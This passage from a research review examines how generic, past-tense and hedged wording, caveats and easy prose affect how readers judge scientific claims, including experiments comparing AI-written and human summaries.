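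A study's topic affected credibility much more than tense did. Psychologists rated the credibility of generics from biomedicine at 3.15 on average and generics from their own field at 2.67. Peters and colleagues did not measure how familiar participants were with each topic, and many people already believe that statins work or that obesity raises the risk of cancer. Changing the tense of such claims would do little to change how credible people find them.

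The breadth ratings are ambiguous. Someone who rates "statins reduce" as applying to all people may believe that statins help everyone, or may only be reporting the sentence's meaning. Peters and colleagues concede that their questions did not separate the two. They argue against the second reading because participants found generics broader but less credible than past-tense claims, so they can't have been responding only to how sweeping each sentence sounded. This argument isn't strong, because a narrow claim is easier to defend than a broad one, and a reader who judged breadth entirely from the wording could still find the past tense more credible.

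Participants gave hedged conclusions the lowest credibility ratings, even though wording such as "might reduce" is almost impossible to prove wrong. They may have been rating how good the evidence behind each sentence sounded, which would explain the low ratings. They were probably not estimating the chance that each sentence was true, since hedged wording should then have scored highest.

The experiment also can't show whether causal wording makes a finding more credible, because the three versions of each conclusion differed in scope and certainty but not in causal strength. About half of the conclusions state an effect in all three versions, as the statin sentence does. Others report only a difference in risk, such as "Patients with endometriosis are at greater risk of infertility." A direct test would compare a causal generic, such as "eating breakfast reduces stress", with an associational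 one, such as "people who eat breakfast are less stressed".

### Laypeople, experts and chatbots

Laypeople took generics more broadly than the relevant experts did and found them more credible, but the chatbots' ratings were higher still.

| Rating of generics, compared with laypeople | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists (136) | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers (65) | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
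| ChatGPT-5 (50 runs) | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (50 runs) | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

The general public may differ from experts more than these laypeople did, since 179 of the 192 had a bachelor's degree and some had studied psychology or biomedicine.

Two explanations could account for the experts' lower ratings. Experts might read a generic as shorthand, because everyone in the field knows that a result comes from a particular sample. If so, changing "reduces" to "reduced" should make little difference to them. Or they might notice how broad a generic claim is and mark it down for overreach, in which case tense should matter more to them than to laypeople. The breadth ratings fit the second explanation. When a conclusion changed from the generic to the past tense, psychologists' ratings fell by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by 0.24 points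 more.

Laypeople and experts disagreed most about the past tense. The gap between laypeople's and psychologists' ratings of breadth was 0.32 points for generics and about 0.8 points for past-tense claims. A scientist who writes "breakfast reduced stress" may think the tense limits the claim to the trial, while many readers still apply it to people in general.

Peters and colleagues attribute the psychologists' caution to knowledge of their own field, because scientists from other disciplines and experts in the humanities did not differ reliably from laypeople. But those groups had only 20 and 19 people. The other scientists rated the breadth of generics 0.23 points lower than laypeople did, not far from the psychologists' 0.32, so scientific training in general could still explain much of the difference.

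Fifty runs of one model are repeated outputs of a single system, so they don't amount to 50 independent opinions or show that the model believes anything. Some of the chatbots' high ratings may also be justified. DeepSeek often supported its scores by citing related findings or an existing consensus, and there is plenty of both for statins.

Peters and colleagues raise the possibility that models overuse generics in summaries because they overrate how credible generics are. The credibility ratings in their study give this little support. ChatGPT-5 rated conclusions about one point more credible than laypeople did, whether the wording was generic, past-tense or hedged, and the effects of past tense and hedging did not differ reliably between the two. ChatGPT-5 therefore seems to rate scientific conclusions highly in general, without a special preference for generics.

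### "Might" and "the study suggests"

Participants did show such a preference in a separate question at the end of the survey, where they chose the best way to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the 432 participants, 345 answered.

| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 64% | 48% | 56% |
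| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 16% | 0% | 40% |
| "XYZ might be an effective treatment" | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 52% | 4% |

Laypeople and experts favoured "suggests" about equally. Many people called the unhedged generic statement overconfident, whereas ChatGPT-5's responses often justified it as clear, direct and easy for non-experts to use. These reasons match the usual advice for lay summaries, so asking a model for clarity could push it towards the broadest wording.

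People often recommended "suggests", even though hedged conclusions were rated 0.14 points less credible on average. Of the 18 hedged conclusions, 12 used "the study suggests" and six used "might". If "suggests" did not lower credibility, "might" must have lowered it by about 0.42 points to produce that average. If both lowered it by 0.14, people were recommending a wording that makes a finding slightly less believable. That would still be rational, since the question was about the best way to communicate a result, and a writer may accept slightly lower credibility for the sake of accuracy.

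Peters and colleagues think "might" caused most of the loss in credibility, judging by participants' comments. One participant objected to a "might" conclusion because it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". The team doesn't report separate ratings for the two hedges, but its data are public, so other researchers could check.

The difference between "might" and "the study suggests" matters in lay summaries. "Might" weakens the writer's commitment to a claim without giving a reason, whereas "the study suggests" makes clear that the claim comes from one piece of research, which others may not confirm. Cochrane's template uses "may", which is similar to "might", to mark low-certainty evidence. If readers take such words to mean that the researchers found nothing much, the template will make weak evidence sound like no evidence.

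Neither hedge removes a causal claim. "The survey suggests that eating breakfast reduces stress" has the form most people preferred and names the study design, but it still implies an effect that the survey can't establish. "The survey found less stress among people who ate breakfast" also attributes the finding to one study, without implying that breakfast caused the difference.

Mentioning the study does not always weaken a claim. *Generic language in scientific communication*, by DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), tested generic claims introduced by words such as "shows" or "demonstrates". According to Peters and colleagues, students often judged these at least as conclusive, important and widely applicable as generic claims without such words. A model that changes "the study suggests" to "the study shows" therefore replaces a hedge with wording closer to an endorsement.

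### How much the past tense does for readers

DeJesus and colleagues (2020), in *How scientists communicate*, examined 1,149 psychology articles and report that 89% described results with generics. Articles with larger samples were no more likely to do so. They then ran experiments with 1,578 online participants and students, who judged findings more important when a generic described them. One example was "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment" (dysphoria is a persistent low mood). The more specific version began "Some people with dysphoria were less sensitive" and ended "under certain circumstances".

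Only the specific version in that pair has the past tense, the word "some" and a condition, and any of these could have made the finding seem less important. When the researchers changed only the tense, the effect mostly disappeared. Clelland and Haigh point out that four of the experiments found no difference in importance between generic and past-tense summaries. A difference appeared when participants saw both versions together and had to choose the more important one, whereas readers of a published summary see only one version.

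Clelland and Haigh tested past tense and the word "some" separately. They took 18 real health news headlines, such as "Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality", and wrote two new versions of each, one in the past tense ("Recovered") and one with "some" ("Some Stroke Patients"). Each of 101 adults read all 18 headlines, six in each form.

| Average answer | Generic | Past tense | With "some" |
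|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the finding (0 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.54 | 5.27 |
| Likely to hold for people from diverse backgrounds (0 to 7) | 4.84 | 4.86 | 4.72 |
| Guessed sample size (1 to 7, where 4 means 101 to 250 people) | 4.14 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| Share of such people who would benefit | 54.2% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

The past tense made no reliable difference to any of the answers. "Some" slightly but reliably lowered all of them except the one about diverse backgrounds. Readers of the generic expected a little over half of patients to benefit, far below the 90% that people inferred about lorches. They did not treat it as a universal rule, presumably because they know that few treatments work for everyone.

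This result seems to conflict with Peters and colleagues, who found that people rated past-tense claims as narrower. They suggest that including experts made the difference. That is probably part of it, but by the same rough calculation as before, laypeople's ratings alone dropped by about a quarter of a point. The breadth scale may explain the rest. One end was labelled "only to the people studied", which is close to what the past tense means, so the scale could have drawn attention to a cue that people usually overlook. Asking people to estimate how many stroke patients would recover gives no such hint.

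Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers tell models to report results in the past tense. This would therefore make summaries more accurate without making them less believable, but many lay readers might not notice the limit that the past tense implies. Clelland and Haigh recommend explicit limits instead, such as "some men". For the breakfast trial, "among the 1,200 adults in the trial" would be clearer still, because readers can't tell from "some" which people are meant or how many.

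None of these headline ratings measured credibility. A reader can find a result important and doubt it, or believe it and not care.

### What a caveat costs

A caveat is a whole sentence about a study's limits, unlike a hedge, which is part of the claim itself. Writers may leave caveats out because they fear boring or confusing readers. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports four sets of experiments that tested whether caveats have these effects.

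In the first set, participants read nine short science stories. Some stories ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, some added a specific reason, and some had no caveat. Different groups answered different questions on scales from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered readers' estimates of the researchers' confidence by 14 points and the specific one by 19. Interest ratings changed by less than half a point. Stories scored 82 for ease of understanding without a caveat and 81 with either kind.

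Readers can respond to a caveat without understanding it. In the second set, Bott and colleagues added an irrelevant fact to the stories. For example, they ended one about testosterone and empathy by saying that the hormone also increased activity in a brain area involved in recognising faces. When the sentence began "One caveat to the findings", readers rated the researchers as about six points less confident. The same fact had no such effect when introduced with "In an exciting development".

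Bott and colleagues take this as encouragement to include even technical caveats. It also means that a drop in perceived confidence is poor evidence that readers understood the problem. A model could make the researchers sound cautious by ending every summary with "more research is needed", but people reading a summary of the breakfast survey would still not learn that nobody had assigned participants to eat breakfast.

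Readers may see researchers as less confident without trusting them less. The questions were only about how sure the researchers seemed, and readers may think better of a scientist who admits doubt. Peters and colleagues cite an experiment by Steijaert, Schaap and van 't Riet in which communicating uncertainty increased trust in scientists by making them seem less biased. Similarly, readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment found the original hedged passages about sweeteners slightly more credible on average than the assertive ones, though the wording of both was artificial.

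The last experiment tested whether caveats might put off editors, using 29 journalism students who judged whether press releases about 16 correlational studies deserved a news story. The caveats stated plainly that such research can't show cause and effect. Neither these caveats nor softer headlines with "may" or "linked to" reliably changed the students' choices. When the students explained their decisions, they mentioned appeal, novelty and audience size far more often than caveats. With so few students, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

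Studies of real news coverage mostly suggest that caveats in press releases do not reduce it. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories. Releases with caveats got no less coverage, and when a release included a caveat about a causal claim, the odds that the news did too were 9.5 times as high. Bott and colleagues mention a study by Schat and others that found slightly less coverage for releases with caveats. Both results are correlational, so press officers may have added caveats mainly to their most exciting stories, which would hide any loss of coverage. The randomised trial by Adams and colleagues avoids this problem for cautious main claims, which did not reduce coverage.

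Bott and colleagues questioned readers immediately after each story. They point out that people tend to remember the gist of a text and forget the details, so readers' caution may fade if they do not see the caveat as central to the story. They suggest that a hedge in the headline may last longer, because people remember headlines more easily than the text below them.

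## Whether easy prose itself makes causal claims more convincing

AI-written summaries are often easier to read than human ones, which might make them more persuasive whatever verb they use. In several experiments, laypeople agreed more with a causal claim when the text supporting it was easy to understand. But in a much larger experiment, ease had no effect on trust. None of the experiments with AI-written summaries discussed so far separates the effect of easy prose from that of causal wording.

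### Ease as a sign of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly more often. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so the students had probably mistaken ease of reading for a sign of truth.

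The effect was small (d = 0.13). Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, had a much larger effect in a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (d = 0.49).

Relying on ease to judge truth can be sensible. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people learn from experience that easy statements tend to be true. In one of its experiments, participants learned the opposite pattern in a training phase and then judged easy statements true less often. A language model can make any claim easy to read, which makes ease a worse guide to truth. Readers could learn to discount it, but only if they found out which easy claims were false, and readers of lay summaries rarely do.

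The colour effect has also failed to replicate. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies based on an earlier finding that a sudden change in colour contrast affects how true statements seem. Participants read high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but they didn't judge them true more often, whether or not the contrast had suddenly changed. After combining these results with published studies, the researchers concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

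The failure to find an effect of text colour doesn't rule out an effect of plain language, though. Pale letters make a sentence harder to see without making it harder to understand, whereas a lay summary changes the wording.

### The easiness effect

In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) had laypeople read short texts supporting causal claims about medical issues. The difficult versions contained many technical terms, which the easy versions replaced with everyday words. In two experiments, participants found the easy arguments more persuasive, felt more confident in their own evaluation and were less inclined to consult an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect. The issue was equally complex in both versions, so understanding the words did not qualify anyone to judge the claim.

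In *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, Fradera (2017) describes a later experiment in which the team used published articles. Seventy-three German participants imagined that a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, for instance that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They read one article about each of four claims, two from sources for experts and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. Both kinds of article strengthened belief in the claims, but participants agreed with the claims more after reading the popular ones. They were also more confident in their judgements after reading the popular articles, according to the team's paper, *When science becomes too easy*.

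The experiment compared different articles rather than two versions of one text. A tabloid may state an effect more firmly than a medical digest or leave out more of the doubts, and either difference could have raised agreement. The experiment therefore shows that popular science writing persuades people, but it doesn't show whether simplicity is the reason.

Scharrer's team isolated the effect of easy wording better in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021). The participants were 43 German undergraduates who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four texts, two attributing climate change to human activity, such as methane emissions, and two to natural factors, such as cycles in solar activity. Every text stated its causal claim in plain language. Only the supporting explanation varied, using either technical terms and abbreviations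 or familiar words.

| Average rating after reading (1 to 7) | Easy explanation | Difficult explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the causal claim | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| Confidence in judging the claim from present knowledge | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 |

All four differences were significant. The paper's text reverses the direction of the last one, but its averages show that participants wanted an expert less after reading an easy explanation.

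Participants rated their agreement with the claims both before and after reading an explanation. The published averages imply that agreement started at about 4.1 in both conditions, then rose by about 0.3 points after an easy explanation and fell by about 0.2 after a difficult one. Part of a plain summary's advantage may therefore come from avoiding the doubt that jargon creates.

Easy prose made a reliable difference only when the claim matched what participants already believed. Difficult and easy explanations of solar cycles left them about equally unconvinced. However, the test of whether prior belief changed the effect of easy prose on agreement fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), so this limit is uncertain. If the limit is real, an easy summary of the breakfast survey would mainly persuade people who already think breakfast is good for them.

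Participants also seemed to notice difficulty more than ease. When they explained their judgements in a letter to an imaginary friend, about a third mentioned comprehensibility after reading a difficult text, but only a few did after reading an easy one.

The easiness effect has two common explanations. One, proposed by Reber and Schwarz, is that people confuse ease with truth. The other is that readers mistake a simple text for a simple topic. Someone who finds a summary of the breakfast survey easy to read might assume that the question is easy to answer, and never wonder whether regular working hours could explain the result. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

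Ease can also increase confidence without improving learning. *Gaining insight through explaining?* (2021) describes an experiment in which students watched either a fluent or a less fluent video lecture on the same material. Both groups learned the same amount, but the fluent-lecture group was more confident about how much they had learned.

### Warnings and a larger test

Warnings have not removed the easiness effect. For *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), researchers turned four psychology abstracts and their plain language summaries into short animated videos. The 179 university students who took part found the research more credible after plain-language videos and felt more able to evaluate it. About half had first watched a 4.5-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it, but this made no difference to their ratings.

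The same paper reviews earlier attempts to reduce the effect. Telling readers that a topic was controversial or complex weakened parts of it. Labelling a text as disputed by fact-checkers lowered agreement overall, but readers still found easy texts more persuasive than difficult ones. Easy texts had the same advantage when the source was plainly not credible. An "AI-written" label might therefore make readers more sceptical without cancelling the advantage of easy prose, although none of these experiments tested such a label.

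The strongest evidence against the easiness effect comes from Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*. In their preregistered experiment, 1,467 lay readers judged four short research summaries that varied in how easy and how scientific the writing was. A more scientific style increased trust in the text and its author, but ease had no effect on trust, regardless of style.

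This sample was about 34 times as large as the one in the climate experiment, so the result deserves considerable weight. Jonas and colleagues measured trust rather than agreement with a claim, but that probably doesn't explain the conflict, because easier prose in the climate experiment raised the author's credibility more than it raised agreement. The conflict may have more to do with how much the versions differed. Readers found some climate texts much easier to understand than others, whereas Jonas and colleagues used summaries meant for laypeople, which may all have been fairly easy. If so, removing heavy jargon could increase belief while further simplification adds little. A model's easy prose would then increase belief less when its summary replaces one by a competent lay writer than when it replaces an abstract.

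### How clear prose could make readers more sceptical

Clear prose might also make a causal claim less convincing, because readers can take a study's limits into account only if they understand them. Many people will get little from "The cross-sectional design precludes causal inference," but "The researchers surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether breakfast or stress came first" gives them a specific reason for doubt.

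In *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, a preregistered experiment with 166 participants, laypeople understood psychology research more accurately from plain language summaries than from abstracts. They also rated the summaries as more credible and were more interested in seeing the full article, according to the review in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*. People can therefore understand research better and also believe it more, so the extra belief isn't necessarily a mistake. Their interest in the full article also means that easy text doesn't always make people feel they have read enough.

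Clarity may also strengthen the reaction readers would have had anyway. The 2021 climate paper describes an experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael in which people read about political policies in simple or complex language. Simple language made them more favourable to policies that fitted their beliefs and more hostile to those that did not. Some readers of the complex versions may not have realised which side a policy was on. In the climate paper's own experiment, where the main claim was always easy to recognise, simpler explanations did not increase hostility to unwelcome claims.

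Experts can be more critical of a study when its causal claim is explicit. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* asked 142 psychology faculty, postdocs and doctoral students to rate hypothetical non-experimental studies. They rated design and analysis 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when the description used ambiguous statistical language than when it used explicit causal language. They also thought the ambiguous versions supported policy recommendations at least as well. This fits Grosz and colleagues' argument that explicit causal claims invite scrutiny. But the experiment varied how explicit the claim was, not how easy the text was to read, and lay readers may not know which weaknesses to look for.

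Lay readers can miss a limitation even when it is included in a plain summary. The most direct attempt to teach them about causality was Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2024), *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge*, in which 2,041 German speakers read plain summaries of psychological meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier research). Some summaries included a statement about whether readers could interpret the effects as causal. Contrary to the team's prediction, people who read these summaries did no better on a question about causality than those who read summaries without the statement.

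Clear prose is even less likely to produce doubt if the summary leaves the limitation out. If a model writes "eating breakfast lowers stress" without mentioning the survey, readers have no reason in the text to doubt the claim, however well they understand it. Both predictions could therefore be right. Easy prose could make readers more critical when a summary explains the study's limits and more credulous when it doesn't.

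### Why comparing AI and human summaries cannot settle the question

When a model simplifies an abstract about the breakfast survey, it may also switch to a causal verb, leave out the study's design and add a possible mechanism, such as steadier blood sugar. If readers of the AI version believe more strongly that breakfast reduces stress, any of these changes could be the reason. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports that adding an explanation was enough to make more readers interpret an analysis as causal.

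Markowitz's experiments cannot separate the effect of easy prose from the effect of causal wording, and adjusting statistically for readability would not fix this. Models add causal claims when asked for plain language, so the AI-written summaries that are easiest to read may also contain the most causal claims. Researchers would then have few easy, carefully worded summaries to compare them with. Readability formulas are also only weakly related to how easy readers find a text, so adjusting for a formula's score would leave much of the difference in ease unaccounted for.

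### An experiment that could separate them

A factorial experiment varies two features independently and tests every combination. For the breakfast survey, the researchers would write four summaries.

| | Associational claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prose | "This cross-sectional investigation assessed habitual breakfast consumption and perceived stress in 1,200 adults. Daily breakfast was linked to lower stress." | "This cross-sectional investigation assessed habitual breakfast consumption and perceived stress in 1,200 adults. Daily breakfast lowered stress." |
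| Easy prose | "Researchers asked 1,200 adults once how often they ate breakfast and how stressed they felt. Daily breakfast was linked to lower stress." | "Researchers asked 1,200 adults once how often they ate breakfast and how stressed they felt. Daily breakfast lowered stress." |

As in the climate experiment, the sentence containing the claim is plain in every version, and any difficult wording is in the text around it. All four versions give the same facts about the study. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random, without learning who wrote it, since a label or a suspicion of AI could change the ratings. They would then rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that eating breakfast reduces stress. The averages below are invented.

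| | Associational claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prose | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Easy prose | 3.8 | 4.6 |

An ordinary comparison of a dense, careful human summary with an easy-to-read, causal AI summary would produce only the averages of 3.6 and 4.6. The other two averages show where the 1.0-point gap comes from.

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Causal wording in hard prose | 4.2 − 3.6 | 0.6 |
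| Ease with an associational claim | 3.8 − 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Extra effect of combining them | (4.6 − 4.2) − (3.8 − 3.6) | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.6 − 3.6 | 1.0 |

The last 0.2 points come from an interaction, in which easy prose adds 0.4 points to agreement with causal claims but only 0.2 to agreement with associational ones. This would mean that easy prose makes overstated claims especially persuasive, which is the main worry about fluent AI summaries.

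How much of the gap is due to ease depends on how the summaries are worded. Simplifying the prose would add 0.2 points if the wording is already careful, and 0.4 if the summaries contain uncorrected causal claims. A paper would usually report the average, 0.3, as the overall effect of ease.

If only the verb mattered, average agreement in each column would be the same for hard and easy prose. If clear writing helped readers notice the survey's limits, easy prose would lower agreement, perhaps from 4.2 to 3.9 for the causal claim.

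Gershman and Ullman found that readers often infer a cause from associational wording, so even the careful versions would not show what people think without a summary. A fifth group that answered the question without reading anything would provide that baseline. It would also show whether easy prose raises belief, hard prose lowers it, or both, as the climate experiment suggests can happen.

The researchers would need summaries of many studies, including some on topics where readers have no firm opinion, and would have to ask readers about their beliefs beforehand. They should also ask separately whether the study itself gives evidence of an effect. To test whether AI authorship also matters, they would need a person and a model to each write all four versions. Otherwise AI would again write only the easy ones.

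If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each person rated one summary, such an experiment would need about 800 readers for an 80% chance of detecting the average ease effect of 0.3 points, and about 7,000 for the same chance of detecting the interaction of 0.2 points. Having each person rate summaries of several studies would reduce these numbers, but an experiment the size of Markowitz's could easily miss the interaction.

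Existing experiments each cover part of this design. Scharrer's team varied how easy the text was to read while keeping the claims causal (the right-hand column). Isch and colleagues varied causal wording in abstracts but did not separately vary ease. Jonas and colleagues' 2023 experiment has the most similar design, but it crossed ease with scientific style and measured trust. None of the AI-summary experiments discussed so far crossed ease with causal wording or asked readers whether one thing causes another, though such an experiment may exist.

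The results so far don't clearly support the invented split, in which wording matters more than ease of reading. In the climate experiment, ease of reading changed agreement with a causal claim by about half a point. In Isch and colleagues' experiment, causal wording had no measurable effect on belief in the cause. The two experiments used materials and questions that were too different to compare the results directly.

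### AI summaries that change attitudes, purchases and recall

AI summaries can influence what people think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

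People who saw a positive summary rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favourably on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a negative one rated it 0.40 points less favourably. These effects are small (d of about 0.25 and 0.27). The negative summaries also reduced people's intention to use the product by 0.35 points, while the positive ones had no reliable effect on intentions.

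Xu and colleagues did not vary how easy the summaries were to read, so the summaries' one-sided content could have caused the shift. Repetition could also have caused it. The summaries contained only information from the search results, so participants read some claims twice, and repeated statements tend to seem truer. To test the effect of easy prose, the experiment would have needed an equally one-sided summary in difficult prose.

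Part of the attitude score came from a rating of whether the product was harmful or beneficial, which is close to a causal belief. One AI summary also left out the study designs given in a search result about raw milk and asthma. The search result mentioned "cross-sectional and cohort studies", but the summary said only that "studies indicate" raw milk "may reduce the risk". Readers could still find the designs further down the page, and the experiment doesn't show whether omitting them from the summary affected anyone's judgement.

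The effect on shopping was much larger. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, though the university describes it as "32% more likely".

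The researchers chose summaries that greatly changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. In their wider tests, models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. People who read that headphones are good have an obvious reason to want them, however easy the sentence is to read. The result is closer to evidence about causal strengthening than about easy prose, because it shows that readers may act on a claim that a summary has changed. It doesn't show how readers would have responded to an equally fluent summary that was faithful to the review.

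*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured factual recall instead. In the first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a ChatGPT summary or in a text adapted from an expert-written blog post. The second, with about 1,900 people, compared AI summaries with Wikipedia articles on the strike and on student protests in the 1960s. Readers of the AI summaries answered more questions correctly in both experiments (d = 0.48 in each). In the second, this was true whether or not readers knew that an AI had written the text.

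Easier prose is a plausible explanation, because the AI summaries in the second experiment had shorter sentences and better readability scores than the Wikipedia articles. But the experiments covered only two events, and the texts also differed in how they arranged and emphasised the facts. In the first experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to include that information, which may have made those facts more prominent.

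Remembering a text also differs from judging it. Karell and colleagues had ChatGPT write some summaries with a conservative or liberal slant, and readers of these summaries still recalled more facts than readers of Wikipedia. If the same applies to science, an easy summary could help people remember that a survey questioned everyone only once, when the summary mentions it, but it could equally help them remember the claim that breakfast lowers stress.
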